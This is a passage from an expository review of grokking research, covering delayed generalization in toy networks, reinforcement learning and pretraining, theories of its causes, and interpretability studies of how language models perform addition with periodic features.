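Toy models do not give a simple forecast for larger ones, because even on the original kind of task, a delay at one scale does not guarantee a delay at another. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) examined modular arithmetic with networks of many sizes, repeating each experiment with ten random starts. As the modulus increased, the range of network sizes that consistently showed a delay became narrower. For the moduli 193, 197 and 199, no size tested produced a delay in all ten runs.

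### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Some of the more striking reports concern reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which a model generates answers, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers typically reuse a limited set of problems many times, so this stage resembles the toy experiments more than pretraining does.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write programs in an invented puzzle language. Before this training, the model had failed all 128 attempts at each puzzle in one family. It learned nothing from a pass-or-fail reward, because every attempt earned the same score. The team therefore began by giving partial credit for each test case a program passed, then switched to pass or fail. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then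 its success rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100%. The same recipe failed on a harder family of puzzles.

Sun and colleagues call this grokking, but the model never went through a period of fitting its training puzzles without generalizing. During the long plateau it could not solve the training or the test puzzles, and it then improved on both together. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of such plateaus for models that learn tasks of increasing length. While a model almost never succeeds, its few rewards come from lucky guesses, which give training little useful direction. Once it succeeds often enough for the rewards to guide training, it improves quickly. This explanation does not require a switch from memorization to a general rule.

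In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report a closer counterpart. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a single mathematics problem. Before step 100, the model was already solving it almost every time, but its average score on six benchmarks rose by another 3.4 percentage points between steps 100 and 1,540. With a different training problem, the score rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Near the end of training, the model's working for the training problem had become a mix of correct calculation and multilingual gibberish, but its answers to test problems remained readable and accurate.

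This meets the broad definition of delayed generalization, and the model had certainly fitted its training case. It lacks the other features of grokking. The model was already solving many test problems when it mastered the training problem, and it improved gradually after that. With 1,209 training problems instead of one, the effect did not appear, because test performance began to fall before the model had mastered the training set.

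Wang and colleagues distinguish their result from grokking for a different reason, which is that weight decay made almost no difference to it, whereas they regard grokking as strongly dependent on such techniques. This argument is not decisive, since the division run used no weight decay. Their other experiments, which are more informative, showed that most of the gain came from the ordinary reward, but that the model improved little after step 150 without an added term that encourages varied answers. The late improvement therefore seems to depend on the model continuing to try different solutions to a problem it can already solve, which a network trained on fixed equations and answers does not do.

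### Which features of grokking survive

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that researchers have seen grokking "almost exclusively" in closed domains, although general-purpose language models have shown conceptually similar behaviour. They add that nobody has yet shown that the quantitative results of grokking experiments carry over directly to large-scale pretraining. For example, it would not be safe to use the length of a delay in modular arithmetic to predict when a language model will acquire an ability.

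The survey describes cases in which an internal mechanism formed before the corresponding ability improved. In one, attention patterns that follow sentence structure appeared before the model did better on a grammar benchmark. In another, circuits for recalling facts formed while performance had plateaued. These cases support the idea that a model's internals can change before its behaviour does, but neither requires the model to have memorized its training examples first.

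The pretraining studies make it plausible that models learn some abilities later than related ones, but none of them isolates a delay between memorizing a set of cases and generalizing to similar cases. The table compares these studies with the division run and with the studies of later training.

| Study | Training cases fitted first | Test cases of the same kind | Delay | Abrupt rise | Use of the training data |
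|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues, division run | yes, almost perfectly | yes, randomly chosen | about a thousandfold | yes, on a logarithmic scale | about 100,000 passes |
| Dziri and colleagues | yes | no, larger problems | none found | no | 40 or 60 passes |
| Lv and colleagues | not shown; overall loss levelled off | no, random strings | from 5 to 15 billion tokens | yes | about one pass |
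| Li and colleagues | loss low and stable, often on unread text | no, questions on similar subjects | only in matched groups | built in by the grouping | about one pass |
| Muckatira and colleagues | 80% accuracy on exposed pairs | yes, but not randomly chosen | 100–900 steps in five of six sets | mostly gradual | about one pass |
| Sun and colleagues | no | yes | none between training and test puzzles | yes | repeated attempts at 742 puzzles |
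| Wang and colleagues | yes, one problem | other mathematics problems | further gains for over 1,000 steps | no | one problem, over 1,000 attempts per step |

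## Do the conditions that produce grokking explain its absence at scale?

If grokking depends on the scarce data and heavy repetition of the toy experiments, researchers should not expect it in pretraining, and its absence there does not count against the toy research. This defence is convincing only if someone worked out these conditions before knowing whether grokking occurred in pretraining, or if researchers also used the theory behind them to make predictions that could have failed.

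A model may show no delayed generalization because it generalizes so early that no gap opens between its training and test results. The delay may also be missing because training ends after the model has fit its training data but before it generalizes. In that case, the model lacks an ability that longer training might have given it.

### Competition between memorizing and generalizing circuits

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes grokking as a competition between two circuits in the same network. A memorizing circuit stores the training answers one by one, while a generalizing circuit calculates them with a rule that also works on new cases.

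Even after a circuit gets every training example right, the ordinary loss keeps pushing its weights up, while weight decay pushes them down. In the theory, training minimizes the ordinary loss plus (α/2)‖θ‖², where α is the strength of the decay and ‖θ‖ is the weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Training therefore favours the circuit that produces a given score with the smaller weight norm, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient circuit.

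In this theory, grokking occurs if the generalizing circuit is more efficient but takes longer to learn. The network memorizes first, and training can then lower the total loss further by strengthening the generalizing circuit and weakening the memorizing one, which raises test accuracy. The team checked this reasoning in a simulation that replaced each circuit with a lookup table, and it reproduced the delay. When they made the generalizing table less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both tables learned at the same speed, the test loss fell together with the training loss.

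### The critical dataset size

The theory also explains why the amount of data matters. To give the right answer a score of o on each of D examples, a memorizing circuit needs a weight norm of P_mem(o, D), which grows with D because the circuit has to store each new answer. A generalizing circuit already gets new examples right, so the weight norm it needs, P_gen(o), stays the same as D grows.

With a handful of examples, memorizing needs less weight. As D grows, it eventually needs more. The critical dataset size, D_crit, is the point at which the two are equal:

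P_mem(o, D_crit) = P_gen(o)

The strength of weight decay does not appear in this equation, so changing it should not move the threshold.

Varma and colleagues measured separately how large a network's weights must be to memorize and to generalize on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorize, and others on so much of the addition table that over 95% of their output came from the general algorithm. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce the same scores, but the generalizing networks did not. However, the required weight size varied considerably between random starts, and some memorizing networks needed smaller weights for the same scores than generalizing ones.

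They then tested what happens on either side of the threshold.

| Training set | Prediction | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Well above D_crit | the generalizing circuit wins | ordinary grokking |
| Close to D_crit | one circuit wins, or the two end up mixed | at least 6 of 200 runs settled at middling test accuracy, one of them at 83% |
| Below D_crit, after the network has grokked on the full table | the network goes back to memorizing | test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero |

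The team named the mixed outcome "semi-grokking" and the return to memorizing "ungrokking". Ungrokking is the more impressive result because the theory required it but only allowed for semi-grokking. Accuracy fell sharply at the same dataset size, however strong the weight decay was. The team also found ungrokking in many other modular arithmetic and permutation tasks.

The threshold is less exact in practice than in the equation. Networks that had already grokked kept about 70% test accuracy when they continued training on 800 to 1,000 sums, but a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues concluded that D_crit is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network learns.

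### Addition modulo 113 compared with pretraining

Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums modulo 113, or about 3,830. Each training step was a full pass through these sums. The network fitted them early and generalized after about 10,000 passes, and training continued to 40,000. The network's dimensions imply roughly 225,000 weights, nearly 60 for each training sum, so it had plenty of room to memorize them.

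The smaller Olmo 3 model was trained on trillions of tokens, nearly 850 per weight, mostly in a single pass. A model of this size cannot store most of its training text word for word, and storing a passage lowers the loss later only if the passage, or part of it, appears again.

The critical dataset size does not explain why the delay is missing at scale, because it is a lower limit, below which a network has too little data to prefer the general rule. Varma and colleagues expect grokking even far above that limit, as long as the network learns the generalizing circuit more slowly than the memorizing one, and they leave open why it is slower. Their theory therefore gives no dataset size at which the delay should end.

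In experiments, Power and colleagues noticed in 2022 that training and validation curves stay together when the training set is large, and Nanda and colleagues later found no gap with enough data. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues wrote in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) that grokking is impossible with infinite data, because the training loss then tracks the test loss perfectly.

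When a model trains in a single pass, every batch of new text is already a test, so it is true almost by definition that the usual graph of grokking will not appear. The model could still change slowly from one internal way of solving a task to another.

Some small tasks inside a large text collection may be exceptions. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and trillions of tokens of web text probably contain most of them many times. A model might memorize such sums before it learns to add, but researchers would have few unseen sums they could use to detect the change.

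More data may not always speed up generalization, even in toy models. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026), whose subtitle refers to "a sweet spot", examines whether adding data keeps speeding up generalization once there is enough to generalize at all. It cites experiments in which networks learned a task from a smaller dataset but failed to learn it from a larger one within the same training budget.

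### Weight decay and inflated initial weights

Researchers can change conditions other than dataset size. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) showed that starting a network with unusually large weights can also produce grokking on ordinary data.

The team measured the lowest training loss a network could reach at each weight norm, and the corresponding test loss. Plotted against the norm, the training loss was L-shaped, high for small weights and close to zero for all larger ones. The test loss was U-shaped, with its minimum at an intermediate norm, w_c. A network that starts with much larger weights quickly reaches a solution that fits the training data but fails on new cases. The training loss there is nearly flat, so it barely changes the weights any further.

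If only weight decay is still changing the norm, the norm shrinks from its starting value w₀ as w(t) = w₀e^(−γt), where γ is the decay rate. It reaches w_c at t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ, so halving the weight decay should double the delay. In modular addition, this relation held across roughly two orders of magnitude.

Liu and colleagues then made networks grok on three kinds of ordinary data:

- **Handwritten digits:** they cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the initial weights.
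- **Film reviews:** with 1,000 reviews and initial weights six times the usual size, the network fitted its training set within 100 steps and began to generalize at around step 1,000, though without a sharp jump.
- **Molecules:** with 200 examples and initial weights three times the usual size, the test loss dropped at around step 10,000.

With standard initial weights, the delays in generalization on the review and molecule datasets disappeared. Larger training sets also reduced or removed the effect. The team also almost eliminated grokking in modular addition by holding the weight norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value.

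Jeffares and van der Schaar treat these results as evidence against the practical relevance of grokking, because the studies they know of that did not inflate the weights report normal generalization. But the results also make the explanation more credible. Liu and colleagues could switch grokking on and off in several kinds of network, which is stronger evidence than a list of differences between toy models and large ones.

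They argue that modular addition groks with standard weights because the task depends heavily on a good internal representation of the numbers. Without one, a network has to treat about p² pairs separately instead of distinguishing only about p cases. Memorizing therefore makes the weights much larger than the general solution needs. With images of digits, the raw pixels are already a fairly good representation, so a network does well on new images from the start.

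Liu and colleagues had "not yet observed clear grokking signals" in language models. They suggested that language may have no representation as tidy as the one for modular addition, and that a pretrained model does not have to learn representations from scratch. The second suggestion can apply only to training after pretraining, because the model learns its representations during pretraining. Both were conjectures made when the team already knew that clear grokking had not been observed.

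Later work has cast doubt on the weight norm as the cause. *Deep Grokking* (2024) compared two networks of the same depth with training sets of different sizes. Their weight norms changed in largely the same way, but they generalized very differently. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) concludes that the correlation is well established but the causal relationship "remains unclear". Weight decay cannot be the difference between toy models and large ones, since developers commonly use it in pretraining too.

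### From nearly fixed to changing features

Kumar and colleagues offer an explanation that does not depend on shrinking weights. A network's features are the quantities it calculates from its input on the way to an answer. In what researchers call lazy training, the weights change so little that the features stay almost as the random starting weights left them, and the network only learns to combine them differently. Its output is then approximately linear in the weight changes:

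f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here x is the input, w₀ denotes the starting weights, and ∇f(w₀, x) measures how sensitive the output is to each weight at the start. In rich training, the features themselves change to suit the task. Kumar and colleagues propose that a network groks when it first fits its training set with its initial features and only later learns better ones.

They tested this on a task in which the network has to learn the square of one combination of D input numbers. A network with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples, while one that changes its features can learn from closer to D. Grokking should be possible when the number of examples is between the two. With 50 examples, their network never generalized. With 120 it generalized late, and with 500 its training and test losses fell together.

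The team controlled how lazy the training was by multiplying the network's output by a constant. If the constant is large, tiny weight changes can fit the data, so the features hardly change. Changing this constant alone could lengthen the delay or remove it, both on their own task and in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had used for modular addition. It also removed the delay that Liu and colleagues had induced on handwritten digits, without changing the initial weights.

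Some of these networks grokked under plain gradient descent without weight decay while their weight norms rose, as in the later StableMax runs. Varma and colleagues had acknowledged that grokking without weight decay shows their explanation to be incomplete, and suspected that some other effect of training also favours the general solution. Kumar and colleagues consider the change from lazy to rich training sufficient for a delay but not necessary, because the modular-addition transformer left the lazy regime early in training and still grokked. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) has since formally analysed the two phases as a fast approach to the lazy solution followed by a slow drift to the rich one.

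With commonly used settings, making a network wider brings it closer to lazy training, so this theory does not imply that large models avoid grokking because of their size. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) interprets grokking as a special case of poor initialization, which researchers can avoid by rescaling the initial weights, the inputs or the outputs. If that is right, large models may avoid the delay partly because their developers tune these settings carefully. Kumar and colleagues tested only small networks, so this remains a conjecture about pretraining.

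### Accuracy as a misleading measure

Part of the effect may also come from how researchers measure success. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, studied a network so simple that they could solve its training mathematically. The network learns to copy another network, and both only multiply the input by weights. The training and test losses both fall smoothly, but the test loss falls more slowly.

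The team counted an answer as correct when its error was below a small threshold. This threshold makes test accuracy rise steeply when the test loss gets close to it, although nothing special happens in the network then. The jump does not mark a change from memorization to understanding.

The length of the delay depends mainly on λ, the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. For λ below 1, it is approximately

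Δt ≈ log(1/(1 − √λ)) / (2η(1 − √λ)²)

where η is the learning rate. At λ = 0.9, with barely more examples than dimensions, the formula gives a delay about 1,400 times as long as at λ = 0.1. It approaches zero as examples come to far outnumber dimensions. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, the network never generalizes perfectly. Even this very simple model therefore has a range of dataset sizes in which grokking occurs, with failure below it and no delay far above it.

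The choice of metric does not explain every delay. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) analyses a linear classifier, which draws a boundary between two classes. A point is classified correctly if it falls on the right side, so there is no error threshold to adjust, yet test accuracy can still lag far behind training accuracy. The delay depends on the training points closest to the boundary. When one class has many more of these points than the other, they slowly pull the boundary out of place before it recovers. In modular addition, too, the test loss stays high long after the training loss has fallen, so accuracy exaggerates how sudden the improvement is but does not create the delay.

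A sudden rise on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of grokking in a language model. Nanda and colleagues cite earlier work in which benchmark scores jumped as language models got larger, while their loss fell smoothly.

### Two-step reasoning over stored facts

The toy task closest to language requires a network to combine facts it has stored. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has learned who Barack's wife is and when Michelle was born, and has to complete "Barack's wife is born in". It must do so in a single step, without writing down the name Michelle. Earlier studies had found that large language models had often learned both facts but failed to combine them, and that larger models still had this problem.

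Wang and colleagues invented 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 random relations to others, making 40,000 single facts. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts and on a random selection of two-step combinations. They left 5% of the facts out of the training combinations and called these facts "out-of-distribution".

With 7.2 combinations in the training set for each individual fact, the network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. By then it got at most 9.2% of the unseen combinations of ordinary facts right. Its accuracy on them approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps, or more than 1,000 passes through the data. It never learned to combine the facts from the set-aside 5%, even after 2 million steps.

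The ratio of combinations to single facts, φ, strongly affected the delay. At φ = 18, the network got 96.7% of the unseen combinations right before it had finished fitting the training set, so there was no delay. When the team added more entities but kept φ the same, the gap between the training and test curves hardly changed. They concluded that the delay depends on the composition of the data rather than its size.

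Circuit efficiency can explain this. A memorizing circuit stores 1 + φ items for each fact, one for the fact itself and φ for the combinations. A generalizing circuit needs at most two copies of each fact, one for the first step and one for the second. At φ = 7.2, memorizing takes 8.2 items per fact and generalizing takes at most 2. Adding entities increases both totals in proportion, so the circuits' relative efficiency stays the same.

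This result weakens the simplest explanation of the missing delay in pretraining. A larger text collection does not make a model combine facts sooner if the ratio of combined to single facts stays the same. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) puts the necessary ratio at about 3.6 for slow generalization and up to 18 for fast generalization, and applies it to each relation separately. A model could then learn to combine facts about spouses but not facts about employers. A language model that reads its text once would not learn to combine facts for relations that fall below the threshold or need a thousand passes.

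Wang and colleagues also examined the network's internal values. They decoded intermediate values into words and used activation patching, which copies values from one run into another to test what they cause. By the end of training, the lower layers looked up the intermediate entity (Michelle in the example), and the upper layers used it to look up the answer. The upper part formed during the long period after memorization. This also explains why the network failed on facts that had appeared only singly in training, since nothing in training required the upper layers to store them. The team suggested that letting layers share stored knowledge might solve the problem.

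### Whether grokking is necessary

Wang and colleagues reported that their fully grokked network was almost perfect on a hard reasoning task at which GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading models at the time, failed badly. This suggested that very long training might be worth doing. He, Zhang and colleagues tested that idea in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (January 2026).

They used a similar set of 40,000 facts about 2,000 entities, with φ = 18 and 2,000 facts that appeared only on their own. Their transformer reused the same weights in successive layers, so a fact stored for the first step was also available for the second. They tested it on combinations involving the facts that had appeared only on their own, which Wang and colleagues' network had never learned to combine.

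The network fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. During the next 200,000, it began to represent the correct intermediate entity when it processed these test questions. Its answers became reliably correct only after 1 million steps. It had used the same path through the intermediate entity for ordinary facts since early in training. He and colleagues therefore argue that grokking slowly connected the remaining facts to this existing path, rather than creating a new way of reasoning.

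They then gave another network additional training questions, each combining one of the set-aside facts with an ordinary fact. The set-aside facts now appeared in both the first and second steps, but never two in one question. Within 300,000 steps, every correct answer to the test questions went through the right intermediate entity. When the network later had to learn new facts, it did as well as the grokked one.

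In a third network's training, the set-aside facts appeared only in the second step of the additional questions. Its accuracy curve looked like grokking, but it did not use the intermediate entity to reach its correct answers. A delayed rise in accuracy therefore does not guarantee that a network has formed the expected circuit.

To test transfer, the team continued training these networks on 2,000 new single facts, along with 8,000 old ones and the combinations of those old facts. The grokked network could immediately use a new fact in the first step. With a new fact in the second step, it found the correct intermediate entity but not the answer. To answer correctly, it needed either another long period of training or many more examples that combined the new facts. The network that had only appeared to grok memorized the new facts but could not combine them with old ones.

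He and colleagues conclude that developers can stop training once a network has fitted its training data, provided it has seen enough combinations. Long training may still be necessary when combinations are scarce. However, the two networks were not solving quite the same problem, because the additional questions made the test easier for the faster one. It had already practised using every relevant fact in a combination, which the grokked network had not.

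The team also acknowledges that its findings may not extend to standard transformers, whose layers have separate weights. Runs of more than a million steps took too much compute for the team to explore the effects of other kinds of additional data. The paper's evidence about reasoning paths comes from decoding intermediate values, which is a weaker test than altering them to see whether the answer changes.

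### Predictions and later explanations

The order of events matters for deciding how much credit the theories deserve.

| What is missing | Proposed reason | When researchers proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| A delay in toy networks with large training sets | the network learns the general solution as quickly as it fits the data | afterwards; Power and colleagues had already observed it |
| Lasting generalization in a grokked network that continues on very little data | memorizing needs less weight below the critical dataset size | beforehand, by Varma and colleagues |
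| A delay in ordinary image classifiers | normal initial weights and useful input features | afterwards, then tested by inducing the delay |
| A delay between training and test loss in pretraining | nearly every batch is new | afterwards; Liu and colleagues had noted the lack of clear signs in 2022 |
| Two-step answers from facts seen only singly | a standard transformer does not store those facts in its upper layers | afterwards; the expectation that shared layers would help came before He and colleagues' experiment |

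The theories have correctly predicted results in advance only for small networks. For pretraining, they mostly explain what researchers already knew, and the argument that each batch contains new data would hold under almost any theory of learning. The absence of delayed generalization in pretraining is therefore no evidence against the theories, but it does little to confirm them.

Varma and colleagues thought a single sudden transition was unlikely in realistic settings. Their explanation of a sharp transition requires one group of efficient circuits that are learned slowly and another of inefficient circuits that are learned quickly, with nothing in between. A language model needs circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and they expected these to vary widely in speed and efficiency. The later pretraining studies are in line with this general expectation, but Varma and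 colleagues did not say which abilities should arrive late.

A harder test would train a large model thousands of times on the same small set of examples and then test it on unseen examples of the same kind, since the theories predict a delay under these conditions. The reinforcement-learning experiment on a single mathematics problem came closest to this. Its late gains disappeared with a larger training set, which is consistent with grokking's dependence on dataset size. But the gains hardly depended on weight decay, so a competition based on weight size probably did not cause them.

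## Do large models calculate with the circuit found in toy networks?

Even without grokking, large models might add numbers with the circuit found in toy networks. Several large models place numbers on circles, as the toy network does, and there is good evidence that they use these circles to add. But when researchers closely examined how one of these models handles months, weekdays and hours, which wrap around like the numbers in modular arithmetic, they found that it does ordinary decimal addition and then converts the result.

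### The Clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found the circuit in a one-layer transformer that had learned to add modulo 113. The network gives each number a an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It represents the number by the cosine and sine of this angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. It then combines the two inputs according to the angle-addition identities:

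cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The result is the point at the angle w(a + b). The network then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. A full turn of the circle leads back to the same point, so the network needs no separate step for wrapping around.

For example, on a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°, so 6 is at 180° and 8 is at 240°. Their coordinates are (−1, 0) and (−0.5, −0.87). The identities combine these into (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°, which is 420° minus a full turn. That is the position of 2, which equals 6 + 8 modulo 12. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbour 3 scores 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

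The gap between the scores of the right answer and its neighbours shrinks as the circle holds more numbers. With 113 numbers, the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from several circles with different values of k, which arrange the numbers in different orders. On the 12-hour clock, k = 5 puts consecutive numbers 150° apart. The answer 3 then scores 0.87 on the first circle and −0.87 on the second, which add to 0. The right answer totals 2, and no other answer totals more than 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

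The team tested this account by altering the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Replacing the scores with this sum cut the test loss to about a fifth of its previous value.

### The Pizza algorithm

Networks of nearly the same design can learn a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the Clock algorithm and described a different one in networks trained to add modulo 59. They are the MIT team that found several algorithms by training many small networks.

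The Clock algorithm must multiply values from a by values from b. Attention makes this possible because it scales what one position contributes by a weight that depends on another. When the team made the attention weights independent of the input, the network learned the Pizza algorithm instead.

This method averages the two points. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 6 and 8 lies at 210°. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 2 on this clock has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, which runs from 30° to 210°. The network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint, or equivalently the pair of opposite pizza slices that contains it. This takes an absolute value, which ordinary neurons can easily compute, instead of a multiplication.

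The score for an answer c is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between a and b. If the two numbers are directly opposite each other, the factor is zero. The midpoints for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are both at the centre of the clock, so a single circle does not distinguish these sums. The network therefore uses several circles. With only one circle left, the Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

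The Clock and Pizza methods both place numbers on circles, so finding circles in a network does not show which method it uses. To tell them apart, Zhong and colleagues compared each method's formula with the network's scores. For single circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

The two may also be versions of one method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem states that remainders can identify a number if the divisors have no common factor. For example, a digit can be identified from whether it is odd or even and its remainder after division by 5. In the networks, each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and together the groups single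 out one answer. Whether a large model uses the toy circuit therefore depends partly on how closely the details have to match.

### Periodic features in pretrained models

A Fourier feature is a direction or plane in a model's internal values that encodes a number as a sine or cosine with a fixed period. A feature with period 2 separates odd from even numbers, and one with period 10 tracks the last digit.

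In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for such features in GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on sums of numbers up to 260, worded as prompts such as "Put together 15 and 93", until it got 99.74% of held-out sums right. They then measured how much each layer raised or lowered the score of every possible answer, and broke these contributions down into waves.

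Waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. Some layers raised the scores of all numbers close to the right answer, while others raised the scores of all numbers that leave the same remainder as the answer when divided, such as every even number when the answer was 108. The five strongest waves in the final scores were enough to pick out 108.

The team removed waves from the model to see whether it needed them. Without the slow waves (periods longer than about 10), accuracy fell to 5.9%, and without the fast ones it fell to 27.1%. The mistakes also fitted the explanation. Removing slow waves from the layers of neurons left answers off by 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still right. Removing fast waves from the attention layers left answers off by less than 6.

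GPT-2-XL therefore uses an important part of the toy method. It works out the answer's remainder for several periods and combines the results. But ordinary sums do not wrap around, so it also needs the slow waves to estimate the answer's size.

Zhou and colleagues next trained the same network on the same sums from random starting weights. It got 94.44% of held-out sums right, and its wrong answers were often off by one. It used only slow waves. GPT-2 Small, trained from scratch in the same way, reached only 53.95%. When the team gave it number vectors from a pretrained model and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs.

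The large model has a representation similar to the toy network's but acquired it for a different reason. Training on modular sums alone produced the circles in the toy network. The fast waves in the large model came from pretraining on text, and training on ordinary sums was not enough to produce them.

The team also found periodic features in GPT-J and Phi-2, two open models that it tested without fine-tuning. It could not examine the internals of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or PaLM-2, but 100%, 100% and 87% of their wrong answers, respectively, were off by a multiple of 10. This is weak evidence of periodic features, because a model that added digit by digit and sometimes failed to carry would make the same mistakes.

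### The helix in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) conclude in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three pretrained models add using the Clock algorithm. They tested the models, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that language models represent a number a by nine quantities: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. With a single period T, the numbers would lie on a helix, like a spiral staircase. A number's height on the staircase gives its size, and its position around the centre gives its remainder when divided by T.

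They tested the helix by activation patching. They ran the model on one sum, then on another with a different first number. During the second run, they inserted the values that the helix predicts for the original first number and measured how much this raised the score of the original answer. For comparison, they repeated this with the model's actual values and with an approximation using the nine directions in which those values vary most. The table gives the largest increase in GPT-J for each task.

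| Task | Actual values | Helix | Nine main directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a divided by 5, without the remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| remainder of a after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The helix did better than the nine main directions on addition and subtraction but worse on division, multiplication and the equation, so the representation of numbers probably has further structure that the helix leaves out. The evidence for addition is strong. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. Removing the helix from GPT-J's internal values did about as much damage as removing those values entirely.

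Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers' helices to the last position in the prompt, from which the model predicts the next token. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. About 1% of the model's neurons were enough to get 80% of prompts right.

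GPT-J may use circles because they tolerate imprecision. Its representations of the numbers up to 99 also lie close to a straight line, so in principle it could add by moving along that line. A simulation of this method, using a line that fitted almost perfectly, gave the right sum less than 20% of the time for answers below 100, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself.

They also examined GPT-J's mistakes. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits required a carry, which makes the forgotten-carry explanation unlikely for GPT-J, though not for the closed models that Zhou and colleagues tested. GPT-J's errors seem to arise in the later step, from the helix to the answer.

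The evidence for the Clock algorithm is weakest for the step between input and output. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that helices for a and b go in and a helix for a + b comes out, but they could not isolate how the neurons combine the two inputs. They suspect that the neurons use trigonometric identities. The Pizza algorithm also starts with circles and ends with the correct angle, so their results do not rule it out. The sum's helix also had less effect in Llama than in the other two models, and they think Llama probably uses a modified method.

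### Heuristics and lookup tables

Other researchers describe addition in large models as a collection of small rules. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", each carried out by particular neurons. It classifies neurons by the results they respond to. One, for example, responds to results between 4 and 6 and mainly raises the scores of "5", "005" and "05".

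*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's study of its own model Claude 3.5 Haiku, traces how the model's internal features influence one another as it produces an answer. A reader's review of the paper describes features that work like entries in a lookup table. One of them becomes active when the two numbers being added end in 6 and 9, and it favours answers that end in 5. Such a feature determines only the last digit, so other parts of the model have to supply the rest.

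These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that responds whenever the result ends in 5 implements a simple rule, but its activity also repeats with period 10, so it could be part of a Fourier feature. A neuron that responds to a range of results helps estimate the size of the answer, as the slow waves do in GPT-2-XL. The remaining disagreement is over whether the rules fit together into one procedure that works for every pair of numbers. To settle it, researchers would have to use a specific procedure to predict what the model will do after an intervention, then test that prediction.

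### Months, weekdays and hours

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it questions such as "What month is six months after August?", which are the closest thing in ordinary language to the toy task. Earlier research had found that language models represent months and weekdays on circles, in calendar order. The toy circuit suggests the hypothesis that the model starts at August and moves six places around a circle of twelve.

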